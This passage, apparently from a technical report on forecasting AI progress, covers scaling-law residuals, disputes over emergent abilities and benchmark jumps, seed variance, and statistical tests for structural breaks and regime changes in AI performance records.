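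A random split mostly tests interpolation, since nearly every test run falls between smaller and larger runs in the fitting data. A flexible method can do well on this test and still be useless for a model 100 times larger, because it has no basis for extrapolating beyond the data. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend such methods for finding the best balance of model size and data. For that purpose, the choice of method made little difference here, even though the Hoffmann formula was measurably wrong. The neural network implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the Hoffmann formula gave 0.51.

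### Finding a missing term in the residuals

The shape of the residuals can also suggest how to repair a formula. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) studied whether language models can run on hardware that saves energy but makes mistakes. They simulated these faults by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero in the model's calculations during both training and testing. Their main experiment used 16 model sizes, from 8 million to 930 million parameters, and 17 fault rates, from 0 to 20%. They trained each combination of size, training length and fault rate with two random seeds.

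The Hoffmann formula fitted the models with faults badly. When McCourt and colleagues averaged the residuals over training lengths and seeds and plotted them against model size, the residuals formed a clear curve. In the Hoffmann formula, the logarithm of the size term A/N^a is a straight line in log N. They let it bend by replacing the term with

exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = ln(N/N₀)

Here N₀ is a reference size of 40 million parameters. This is the old term if α₂ is zero, but if α₂ is positive, the loss falls increasingly fast as models grow. With this one extra parameter, the remaining error was close to the variation between repeated runs, so further terms could improve the fit only a little. McCourt and colleagues judged this from plots, but their design, with about 50 combinations of model size and training length at each fault rate, would also allow a lack-of-fit test.

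A wrong value for the irreducible loss can also create a bend. McCourt and colleagues had to fix that value, at 1.55, because their models were too small to determine it, but raising it to 1.85 meaningfully changed only α₁. They also found the bend in the raw losses after subtracting only the part due to limited training data. When they resampled the runs and refitted the formula 1,500 times, α₂ was almost uncorrelated with the other parameters, so its value didn't just offset changes in one of them.

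The result may be specific to McCourt and colleagues' training recipe. More careful tuning methods slightly improved the large models but also caused systematic deviations from the usual scaling laws, so they kept to conservative settings.

McCourt and colleagues fitted the new term to the same runs that had revealed the bend, so it is also untested at larger scales. Unless faults also raise the irreducible loss, the term must fail at some scale, because it would eventually imply that models trained with faults outperform models trained without them. They estimate that extending the experiment to 100 billion parameters would take about 10^26 operations, or 100 million GPU-hours.

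## Sudden jumps on benchmarks: the metric or the model

A benchmark score can jump even when the loss stays on its curve. The scoring rule turns a model's probabilities into passes and fails, and this conversion can make steady progress look sudden. An analyst should work out how large a jump the scoring rule alone would create before concluding that the model has changed.

### How scoring creates a jump

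Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the errors are independent, it gets an n-token answer right with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per token | Score on 10-token answers | Score on 50-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
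| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

When per-token accuracy p is 0.60, raising it by one percentage point adds about 0.1 points to the score on answers of n = 10 tokens. At 0.95, the same gain adds about 7 points. A plot of the score would stay nearly flat and then rise steeply, with the rise coming later for longer answers. Errors often cluster, because a model that starts an answer correctly tends to finish it correctly. This makes the score higher than the p^n expected from independent errors, and the rise less steep.

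Any pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao writes a pass rate as the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold. The less the questions differ in difficulty, the faster the pass rate rises. Suppose the underlying score rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in compute, and the questions' thresholds are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 0.2 units, the pass rate goes from 2% to 98% within about a sixfold increase in compute. If it is one unit, the same rise takes a 10,000-fold increase. Tests of a single skill are therefore more likely to show jumps than broad exams.

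Guessing hides early progress on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that can answer 4% of the questions and guesses on the rest should score 28%, compared with 25% for pure guessing. On a 200-question test, that gap is only about one standard error. Multiple-choice scoring also ignores near misses. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 32% gets no credit, although a tiny shift in those probabilities would earn it full credit.

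Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can reach. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that improves from 95% to 99% true accuracy goes from about 90% to 94% on the benchmark. It makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but its progress seems to be levelling off.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

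People can easily misread a flat curve as a sign that a model lacks something other than scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which also predicted text left to right and beat chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. Compute rose about tenfold between those two PaLM models, so we can't tell from these results whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

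Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the pattern. On six of the tasks with jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they considered scoring at best a partial explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model can't lose credit for a long answer that is only partly right, and because they couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

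Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric was the main cause of these jumps. Their central test was to rescore the same model outputs with a different metric. Quanta Magazine reported that when they scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was right, performance improved gradually as models grew, as the exact-match calculation predicts. This is strong evidence about arithmetic, but it doesn't show that every jump has the same cause.

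In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps that changing the metric didn't remove. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or amount of training data. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which tested exam knowledge and mathematical word problems in both languages, models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

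Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option also started to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which sums the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer (lower is better), had already been improving before that point, but this doesn't show that the models were learning the material. For example, a model that knows nothing and always gives option A a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to spread its guesses evenly, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing. The models in the study did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell to about 2.2.

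A threshold in loss can produce a jump with scale even if the loss itself follows a smooth law. If the loss at a fixed amount of data is E + (N₀/N)^a and the ability appears when the loss falls below η, the model needs at least

N = N₀ · (η − E)^(−1/a)

parameters. The difficulty is that an analyst who has seen only models above η has no way to measure it.

The value 2.2 isn't universal either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Du and colleagues also tried continuous metrics only on the exams, so exact-match scoring may still explain part of the jump on word problems. Even on the exams, a very slow early rise in scores could look flat. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that metrics explain every jump. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that metrics explain some jumps but not all,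 since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

### Training runs that split into two groups

Most of this debate relied on one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds and found that on some tasks the runs split into one group that succeeded and one that failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed, and the probability of success mostly changed gradually with size.

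An invented example shows how this creates jumps. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most likely score of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but no single run scores anywhere near it. Someone who trains one model of each size will usually see a jump, and where it appears depends on luck. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. The standard deviation is of little use here because it is so large. At size 2 it is 42 points, so every possible score lies within two standard deviations of the average.

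Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or with two attention heads (the components that decide which earlier tokens to use) per layer, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger. Researchers who trained only one model of each size would therefore have overestimated how large a model has to be to learn the task.

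The scoring rule didn't cause the split. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and the runs still formed two groups.

They found a similar pattern in a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Retraining it from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still failed while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. With 10% MMLU, the distribution of losses on the questions across runs also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while the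 distribution of ordinary training losses had only one.

The split on MMLU therefore mostly reflects whether a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format, and less how much it knows. Resetting the top layers may also produce more or less variation than full retraining. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on frontier models, so we don't know how often their jumps come from lucky seeds.

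Changes in the share of runs that succeed can also make larger models appear worse. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and then rose again as they made the networks wider. The successful runs improved steadily with width, but the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when a skill appears, using copies saved throughout the ten-seed Pythia runs described earlier. In one task, the model had to continue a repeating sequence. The skill appeared at different times with different seeds, and some small models never learned it. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then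 rose abruptly between two saved copies, so here the model itself changed suddenly.

They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy from just before it. This change alone recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the skill depended on learning which parts of the text to attend to. Their main tests used single prompts, and the largest model had 410 million parameters, so abilities that combine many skills may appear more gradually.

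### How many benchmarks scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results on 46 tasks to test whether jumps are rare enough for forecasters to treat as exceptions. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the models' loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard.

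They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In the first, scores fell as the loss improved, and in the second, they changed direction. The third group had a noisy trend and the fourth had no visible trend. The fifth showed a breakthrough, where an S-shaped curve fitted better than a line.

The 39% figure depends on where they drew these boundaries, and they gave no numerical cut-off for a close fit. It also includes only tasks that follow a line, which is a stricter standard than following any known curve. An analyst could fit the breakthrough tasks well once the rise had started. Some of the noisy and trendless tasks might also look regular with more questions or a wider range of models.

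More worryingly, a seemingly harmless change to the experiment could change a trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure all their losses on a shared validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the validation text was C4, but C4 models did better when it was computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons. Only the losses changed, which moved the points sideways on the plot.

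Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, one study's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while the other's followed a clean trend. The studies differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task because a version of the evaluation software contained wrong answers.

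A single benchmark score that deviates from its fitted curve is therefore weak evidence about the model, unless earlier scores on that benchmark, run the same way, followed the curve. Lourie and colleagues add that better measurement might make more tasks predictable, just as better methods made neural networks easier to train.

### Predicting scores without choosing a curve

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, the same three researchers and two colleagues (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast benchmark scores during a training run without assuming any particular curve. NeuNeu uses the scores so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens. They kept these probabilities separate because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

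Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. They then gave it the first 20% of new runs and had it predict the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to each task. The S-shaped curves had a large advantage because they used the true future loss. The broken power law from the previous section also used it and still did worse than NeuNeu.

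But NeuNeu had an advantage because it was given the early scores of the run it was predicting, and the fitted curves didn't use them. Hu and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of the improvement to learning from score histories with a neural network, and 10% to the token probabilities. Early scores alone don't guarantee good predictions. Another neural network that was given them, but was trained on artificial learning curves, did only about as well as the S-shaped curves.

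NeuNeu also predicted scores well on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues left out of its training, and for models with up to 12 billion parameters, although its training data came from models with at most 1 billion. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores. This suggests that many benchmark trends are irregular but not random, and that they look unpredictable partly because researchers fit them with a fixed formula.

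The method needs the first fifth of a training run, so it can't forecast a model's performance before its training starts. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, and most of their comparisons involved small models. A low average error over 66 tasks also doesn't show that the method can predict a rare jump.

### How many sudden skills add up to a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how overall loss can fall smoothly even if models learn some skills suddenly. The paper treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, or quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. The network learns the most frequently used skills first, and a skill's frequency of use falls as a power of its rank.

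Suppose that text calls for the skill of rank k with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that each use of a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss. After a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count, the reducible loss falls as a power law in parameter count with exponent α.

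With α = 0.5, a model that has learned 100 skills still has about 7.6% of the reducible loss of a model that has learned none. Learning the next skill removes only 0.5% of what remains, too little to see on a plot of the loss. Between 100 and 200 skills, the reducible loss falls smoothly by 29%. But the score on a benchmark that tests only the skill of rank 150 stays at zero until the model learns that skill, then jumps to 100%.

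A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out sudden changes in what a model can do. A jump on one benchmark is also no reason to expect a break in the loss, because the jump may be a real regime change for that task while the scaling law for the loss continues to hold.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its prediction on toy datasets, but they had only tentative evidence that skill frequencies in large language models follow roughly the right power law. Baherwani and colleagues saw something similar in an artificial task that required learning 16 separate rules. The overall loss fell in steps, and each step occurred because the network suddenly learned one rule.

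However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, although its predictions for model size are good. The shared threshold that Du and colleagues found is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the model. Exams and word problems presumably need different skills, so they should have started to improve at different losses unless both depend on the same skill.

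### Checking whether a jump is real

The easiest check is to rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric. If the analyst has the model's probabilities, the best metric is usually the probability of the correct answer, or its logarithm. Otherwise, partial credit such as the share of correct digits can help. Because of the problem with the Brier score, the analyst should compare the result with the score of a model that has no information about the answers. If the continuous metric rises steadily through the scale where the original score jumped, the scoring rule probably created the jump.

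Analysts should also plot the continuous metric for individual questions. If a model learns each of 1,000 questions suddenly but at a different scale, the average will be smooth, and anyone who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that the model learned each question gradually.

Testing on more questions can reveal progress when scores are close to zero. In the exact-match example, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets 0.1% of 10-token answers right, and one with 0.60 gets 0.6%. On 200 questions, the weaker model has an 82% chance of scoring zero and the stronger one has a 30% chance, so both may appear unable to do the task. On 10,000 questions, they should get about 10 and 60 right, so the improvement is clear long before the apparent jump.

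A jump that remains after both checks might still not happen again with another seed. The analyst should retrain models just below and just above the jump and plot every result, since an average would hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. A few seeds may not be enough to reveal the split. If 20% of runs fail, three runs have a 52% chance of all succeeding or all failing, and even ten have an 11% chance. When retraining the large model is too expensive, training smaller models from the same family can at least show whether the task tends to split runs this way.

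## Testing for a regime change

If none of these checks explains a deviation, the relation between input and outcome may really have changed. Economists and climate scientists have tested for such changes for decades. Their methods work for AI too, but AI records are short and often don't meet the tests' assumptions.

### Why an exponent can change

The exponent of a scaling law depends on what is limiting the model. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of limit. In the resolution-limited regime, a network approximates a smooth function by dividing the data into small regions and predicting separately in each. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many examples. The loss then falls as D^(−n/d), where D is the number of examples and n is about 4 for many networks. With d = 16, the exponent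 is 0.25, and halving the loss takes 16 times as much data.

In the variance-limited regime, the network has plenty of data for its size. Its loss is close to what it would reach with unlimited data, and the remaining gap depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. That gap shrinks as 1/D for any kind of data, so halving it takes only twice as many examples. A network of fixed size can therefore enter this regime as its training data grow. Its total loss still flattens, because its size limits how low the loss can go.

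The same two regimes exist for model size, and Bahri and colleagues observed all four regimes in experiments. Switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs changed the exponent a lot, while merging image categories into broader ones did not. The predicted link between the exponent and d held well on synthetic tasks but was less clear on real images.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) traces the limits to the structure of the data. It treats data as points on a grid and links neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Above a critical density of links, one huge cluster dominates, and learning means approximating a single function. At or below that density, there are many separate clusters, which act like the independent skills in the quantization model.

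At the critical density, the loss is a sum of two power laws in the amount of data. One term comes from clusters missing from the training data and has an exponent of 0.5. The other comes from imprecise predictions within clusters, and its exponent depends on the network. Brill's simulations matched the theory, but they used a simple nearest-neighbour method instead of a neural network. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for data is 0.37, which Brill takes as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently. It could also mean that the theory doesn't describe language well.

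When two sources of error add up, the one that falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the total. Suppose the reducible loss is x^(−0.5) + 0.01·x^(−0.1), where x is scale. The exponent measured near x = 100 is 0.48, but it falls to 0.30 near 100,000 and 0.12 near 100 million. If the second term is too small to measure in the earlier models, no curve that their results support would have predicted the flattening, so the flattening counts as a regime change, though a gradual one with no obvious breakpoint.

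A sum of this kind can only get flatter on log-log axes, so it can't explain a loss that starts to fall faster, such as the one Großmann and colleagues found in materials science. A real acceleration needs another cause, such as better data or a new training method.

### Six ways to look for a break

| Method | Input | Statistic | Assumption that AI data often violate | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
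| Chow test | Scores and one date | F for two lines against one | The analyst chose the date without looking at the scores | A "break" at a famous release, although the change came earlier or gradually |
| Largest-F test | Scores in order | Highest F over all candidate dates | Noise is independent and equally large throughout | A low, broad peak, with many dates fitting almost equally well |
| Bai–Perron | Scores and a maximum number of breaks | Largest F for each added break | Every segment contains enough releases | Several short segments that together follow a smooth curve |
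| Segmented regression with BIC | Scores and a list of formulas | BIC of each formula | The list includes a good smooth curve | A break that narrowly beats a straight line |
| CUSUM | Residuals from the old curve, as they arrive | Running sum of the residuals | The old curve is exactly right | A slow, steady climb |
| Bayesian change-point model | Scores and prior probabilities | Probability of a break at each date | The listed possibilities include the true one | A high total probability, spread over many dates |

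### Fixing the date or searching for it

The Chow test fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines before and after a chosen date. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared residuals for one line and two lines, then

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − 2k))

where n is the number of releases and k is the number of parameters per line. Suppose an index covers 20 releases, one every 0.1 year, with S₁ = 110 and S₂ = 64. A straight line has two parameters, so F = (46/2)/(64/16) = 5.75, and p is 0.013.

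This p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. Hansen (1992) describes economists who tested for a break at the 1974 oil shock. They knew of that date because growth had slowed after it, so the usual test no longer applied. An analyst who picks the first reasoning model as the break date because the chart bends there makes the same mistake. Even when the date is chosen properly, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) point out in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

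An analyst who doesn't know the date of the break can calculate F for every candidate date and take the largest. Trying more dates makes a high value more likely from noise alone, so the threshold has to be higher. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) developed the theory for such tests, and a corrected table (Andrews, 2003) gives large-sample thresholds for k·F. With two parameters, the 5% threshold is 5.97 for a break date fixed at the midpoint and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the record. In the example, k·F is 11.5, so the break is significant if the analyst chose the date in advance, but not if the date came from a search.

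In small samples, even the higher threshold is often too low. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a seven-parameter model of US economic growth for a break, using about 200 quarters of data. The p-value is 0.008 under the standard theory but 0.106 with a bootstrap.

Boldea and Hall recommend always using the bootstrap. The analyst fits a single line, multiplies each residual by +1 or −1 at random, and adds the results back to the line. This gives an artificial record with no break, for which the analyst computes the largest F. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial records whose largest F is at least as high as the real one. Each residual stays at its own date, so the method allows for noise that grows or shrinks over time. It also assumes that releases are independent, but models from the same family are not, so it would be safer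 to give all residuals from one family the same random sign.

The theory behind the table requires the distribution of the inputs to stay stable. AI time trends don't meet this requirement because their input is release date, which only increases. This is another reason to simulate the threshold.

The search also shows how well the data determine the date. A plot of S₂ against the candidate date should have a sharp minimum at a real, large break. For US growth, the plot had a shallow minimum at the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while a more cautious one gave 1981 to 2011, the end of the data.

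### Breaks near the end of the record

Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which the largest-F test is worst at finding. The usual rule excludes breakpoints in the first and last 15% of the record because a line fitted to very few points is unreliable. If 40 releases came before a breakpoint, the search can't include it until eight releases have come after it.

Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test that can work with as few as one new observation. It measures how badly the old relation fits the last m observations, then repeats this for every earlier stretch of m observations. The p-value is the share of earlier stretches that fit at least as badly. Unlike the Chow test, the test doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed.

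However, the test has low resolution in short records. With 12 earlier releases and four new ones, there are only nine earlier stretches to compare, so if even one fits as badly as the latest four, p is 0.11. Hansen (2012) used the test on the last three years of his growth data, for forecasts one to eight quarters ahead. One of the eight p-values was 0.02, but the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.95, and he found no evidence of a break. If the tests had been independent, there would have been a 15% chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck.

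### Several breaks

Progress may have changed pace more than once. The Bai–Perron method first tests no breaks against one or more, then one against two, and so on until adding another break doesn't significantly improve the fit. A record of 30 releases contains at most 465 segments, so a computer can fit a line to each and quickly find the best combination. Boldea and Hall suggest allowing up to five breaks and requiring p < 0.01 at each step, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

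This procedure can stop too early. If progress speeds up for a year and then returns to its old pace, adding a single break may hardly improve the fit, so the analyst stops before testing for two. In *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) therefore recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a chosen maximum. They also report that estimating breaks one at a time, which works in many other settings, can fail for straight-line trends, so the analyst should estimate all the dates together.

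AI records rarely have enough data for this. Five breaks would split 30 releases into six segments of five. In the example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, each segment's slope would have a standard error of 6.3 points a year.

In segmented regression, the analyst fits a line with no break, one break and so on, then picks the fit with the lowest BIC. For the 20 releases, adding a break lowers the first term of BIC by 20·ln(110/64) = 10.8. It also adds three parameters (a second intercept, a second slope and the date), which raise the penalty term by 3·ln 20 = 9.0. The break therefore lowers BIC by only 1.8, which is close to a tie. If the analyst forgets to count the date as a parameter, the difference grows to 4.8 and the break looks much more convincing.

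### Telling a level shift from a slope change

Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year until its slope doubles to 28. In another possible world, the index jumps by 3.5 points once and then keeps its old slope. The average score has changed by the same amount in both worlds after four releases:

| Years since the break | Points above the old trend if the slope doubles | Points above the old trend after a 3.5-point jump |
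|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 |

Over the first four releases, the two patterns never differ by much more than the 2 points of noise in a single score, but by the end of the year they differ by 10.5 points.

To separate them, the analyst has to estimate the new level and the new slope together. Even if the breakpoint and the old trend are known exactly, the standard error of the new slope is

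2/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ are the release dates after the break and t̄ is their average. For four releases, the sum is 0.05 and the standard error is 8.9 points a year. The true change of 14 is then only z = 1.6 standard errors. For six releases, the standard error falls to 4.8 and z rises to 2.9. A test at the 5% level has about a 35% chance of detecting the doubled slope after four releases and 83% after six.

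These figures are optimistic because they are calculated with a known old slope and a known date of change. Estimating the old slope from ten earlier releases lowers z after six releases from 2.9 to 2.7. Searching for the date has a larger effect because it raises the threshold for detection. For one changing parameter, the threshold in Andrews's table is 8.68, which corresponds to z = 2.95. The chance of detection after six releases then drops to about half, even if the old slope is known exactly.

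Tracking releases over a longer period improves the test more than adding releases within the same period. Spacing four releases 0.2 years apart instead of 0.1 halves the standard error and gives a z of 3.1. Doubling the number of releases within the same period reduces the standard error by less than a third.

An analyst can get a much smaller error by assuming that the level didn't jump, so that the new line has to start where the old one ended. The z for the first four releases then rises from 1.6 to 3.8. But under this assumption, a jump of 4.2 points with no change in slope will look exactly like a doubling of the slope.

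Climate researchers face the same choice. *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) allows the rate of warming to change but not the temperature to jump, and warns that allowing a jump as well can give misleading results. This restriction suits temperature, which is unlikely to jump permanently from one year to the next. AI scores can jump when developers adopt a new method, so an analyst should fit the trend with and without a jump and report both results.

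### Monitoring new releases

The tests so far look back at a finished record. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that checks each new observation as it arrives. If r is the latest residual divided by the standard deviation of the noise, the running sum is

new sum = max(0, old sum + r − a)

and the analyst raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance a stops ordinary noise from building up. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting it to half the shift the analyst wants to detect, and give 0.5 as a common default.

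In the example, the doubled slope and the jump of 3.5 points each bring the sum to 5.0 on average after four releases (ignoring the times when noise resets it to zero). With h = 4, CUSUM would typically raise an alarm at about the same time for both. It can quickly detect that something has changed, but the alarm doesn't show which kind of change it was. Hansen (1992) notes that the CUSUM test economists use is essentially a test for a change in level.

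With these settings, if nothing has changed, a false alarm comes after about 340 releases on average (the average run length). This figure assumes that the old curve is exactly right. If the analyst underestimates the old slope by 2.2 points a year, which is one standard error for a line fitted to ten releases, the sum will pass the alarm threshold of 4 by about the 13th release, even though nothing has changed.

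A Bayesian change-point model starts with a probability that a break has happened and a range of plausible sizes for it, then updates both with the data. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% prior probability to a slope change at a known date. Their prior for its size is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 14 points a year. If the estimated change is 14 points a year, the probability of a break rises to 24% after four releases and 79% after six.

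This answers the forecaster's question more directly than a p-value, but it depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst considers changes of 100 points a year plausible, the same six releases raise the probability to only 46%, because most such changes would have been far larger than 14. When the date is unknown, the analyst also has to divide the prior probability among the candidate dates. The final probabilities compare only the possibilities included in the model. If those are a straight line and a sharp break, and the true curve bends smoothly, the model will put nearly all the probability on a break.

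### How a smooth curve produces a false break

Fitting a single straight line to data can miss a real change in pace, as *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) illustrates with NASA's global temperature record. But fitting several straight segments can produce a breakpoint where none exists.

Suppose an index follows 10t + 2t², where t is time in years, so its slope rises smoothly from 10 to 26 points a year over four years. There are 40 releases with 2 points of noise. Two separate lines fit best when they meet around t = 2, with slopes of about 14 and 22. k·F is typically about 50, far above the threshold of 11.72. The analyst would report, with overwhelming statistical significance, that progress sped up by more than half at the start of year three. Progress did speed up, but steadily over the four years, and the breakpoint is an artefact of fitting two straight lines to a smooth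 curve.

The test gives this result because it compares a broken line with a single straight line, and the single line is clearly wrong. Comparing the broken line with a smooth curve is more informative. In this example, a quadratic typically beats the broken line by about 10 points of BIC, because it fits slightly better with fewer parameters. The choice also changes the forecast for one year after the data end, from a score of 93 with the broken line to 100 with the quadratic.

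New data can also expose a false breakpoint, because a real break should stay at about the same date as the record grows. For the quadratic, the best breakpoint is always near the middle of the record, so it moves from year two to year three when the record grows from four years to six.

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) tests a constant rate of warming against a curve, without trying to date a break. It repeats the test as the record gets longer and corrects for the number of tests. This finds when acceleration becomes detectable, which may be well after it began. The same approach would let us test whether AI progress is accelerating without answering the harder question of whether it changed on a particular date.

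### Evidence from outside the curve

A break test can show at most that the old relation doesn't fit the whole record. A missing factor can produce the same test result, as Hansen (1992) warns, so analysts also need to know what changed in the systems.

The most common evidence for a regime change is a new method that appeared around the time of the break, but this is weak evidence by itself. Suppose developers introduced six notable methods in three years, and an analyst accepts any breakpoint within 0.1 years of one of them. If the six windows don't overlap, they cover 1.2 of the three years, so a breakpoint caused by noise has a 40% chance of matching a method.

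The evidence that a method caused the break is much stronger if some developers adopted the method and others didn't. If it was the cause, models that use the method should leave the old trend, while models without it, including those released later, should stay on the trend. If both groups speed up together, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the benchmark or the amount of compute. The comparison isn't perfect, because early adopters may differ in other ways.

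Researchers can also look for a change inside the model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training. Early on, the models quickly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their loss curves had a visible bump. During the same short period, the models developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Models with only one layer, which can't form these heads in the usual way, had no such bump. When the researchers changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier.

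Baherwani and colleagues have since provided more direct evidence. They restored most of a skill by transplanting attention patterns from just after a jump. But both studies concern changes during training. To support a break between small and large models, researchers would have to show that the mechanism is present in models above the breakpoint and absent or much weaker in those below.

The most convincing evidence of a regime change is that removing the suspected cause restores the old relation. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) did this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* with a toy model that has to compress many features into fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions is the model's width. Some features are much more common than others. The model can store only the most common ones, or store them all in overlapping form, which is called superposition.

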